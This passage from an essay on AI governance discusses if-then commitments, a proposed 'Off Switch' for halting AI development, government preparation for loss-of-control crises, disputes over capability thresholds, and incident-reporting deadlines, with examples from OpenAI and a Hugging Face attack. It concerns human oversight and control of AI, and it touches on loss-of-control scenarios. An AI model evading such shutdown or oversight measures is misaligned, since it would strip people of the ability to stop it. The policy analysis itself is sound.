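Most of the lag in the scandals was time spent deciding, and some of those decisions could be made before a warning arrives. In an "if-then commitment", a developer or government agrees to take a particular step, such as tightening security or stopping a training run, if an AI system crosses a certain threshold. Nobody needs to predict when that will happen, and when it does, officials don't have to start by arguing about who is responsible and what they are allowed to do.

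Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take the idea further. They think AI is likely to cause human extinction on its current course and want an eventual international halt. But they argue that even people who disagree should want an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development if governments decide to. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, though a country might still object to the monitoring involved, or fear that a rival would use the switch against it.

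Much of what a government would need in an AI crisis is hard to improvise. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might have to do in such a crisis and rated 13 of them in a pilot study. They judged that all but one would usually need preparation, and that up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable in some scenarios involving loss of control. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two per item, and put little weight on the exact results. But the general point fits the scandals, where an ombudsman or a tribunal could identify a problem and still lack the power to end it. Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but a report is of little use if the agency receiving it cannot investigate or intervene.

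The main objection is that people disagree about the thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish different ones and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. People may dispute even an agreed test once a machine passes it. For decades many people treated the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a human in conversation, as a major milestone, but when AI systems passed versions of it, much of the discussion was about whether the tests had been done properly. A company with a valuable model has even more reason to dispute the result. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training after concluding that the model might have reached the company's own "Critical" threshold.

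As a partial answer, Ortega proposes requiring companies to explain in writing, before releasing a powerful model, why it does not endanger national security. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The company would then be arguing against its own earlier statement. It could respond by claiming as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency might review the document before the model is released. The proposal covers only models already open to the public, so it could miss a breach during internal testing, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

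A deadline is harder to dispute than a threshold. The Robodebt royal commission's three-month limit on draft legal advice applies however bad the advice is, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to any top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false. Under OpenAI's rule, the run stays paused while people argue about the danger. Some false alarms will interrupt useful work, which is tolerable for a training run but much less so for a model that hospitals or power companies rely on. Someone also has to enforce the deadline, which OpenAI apparently failed to do in September 2026.
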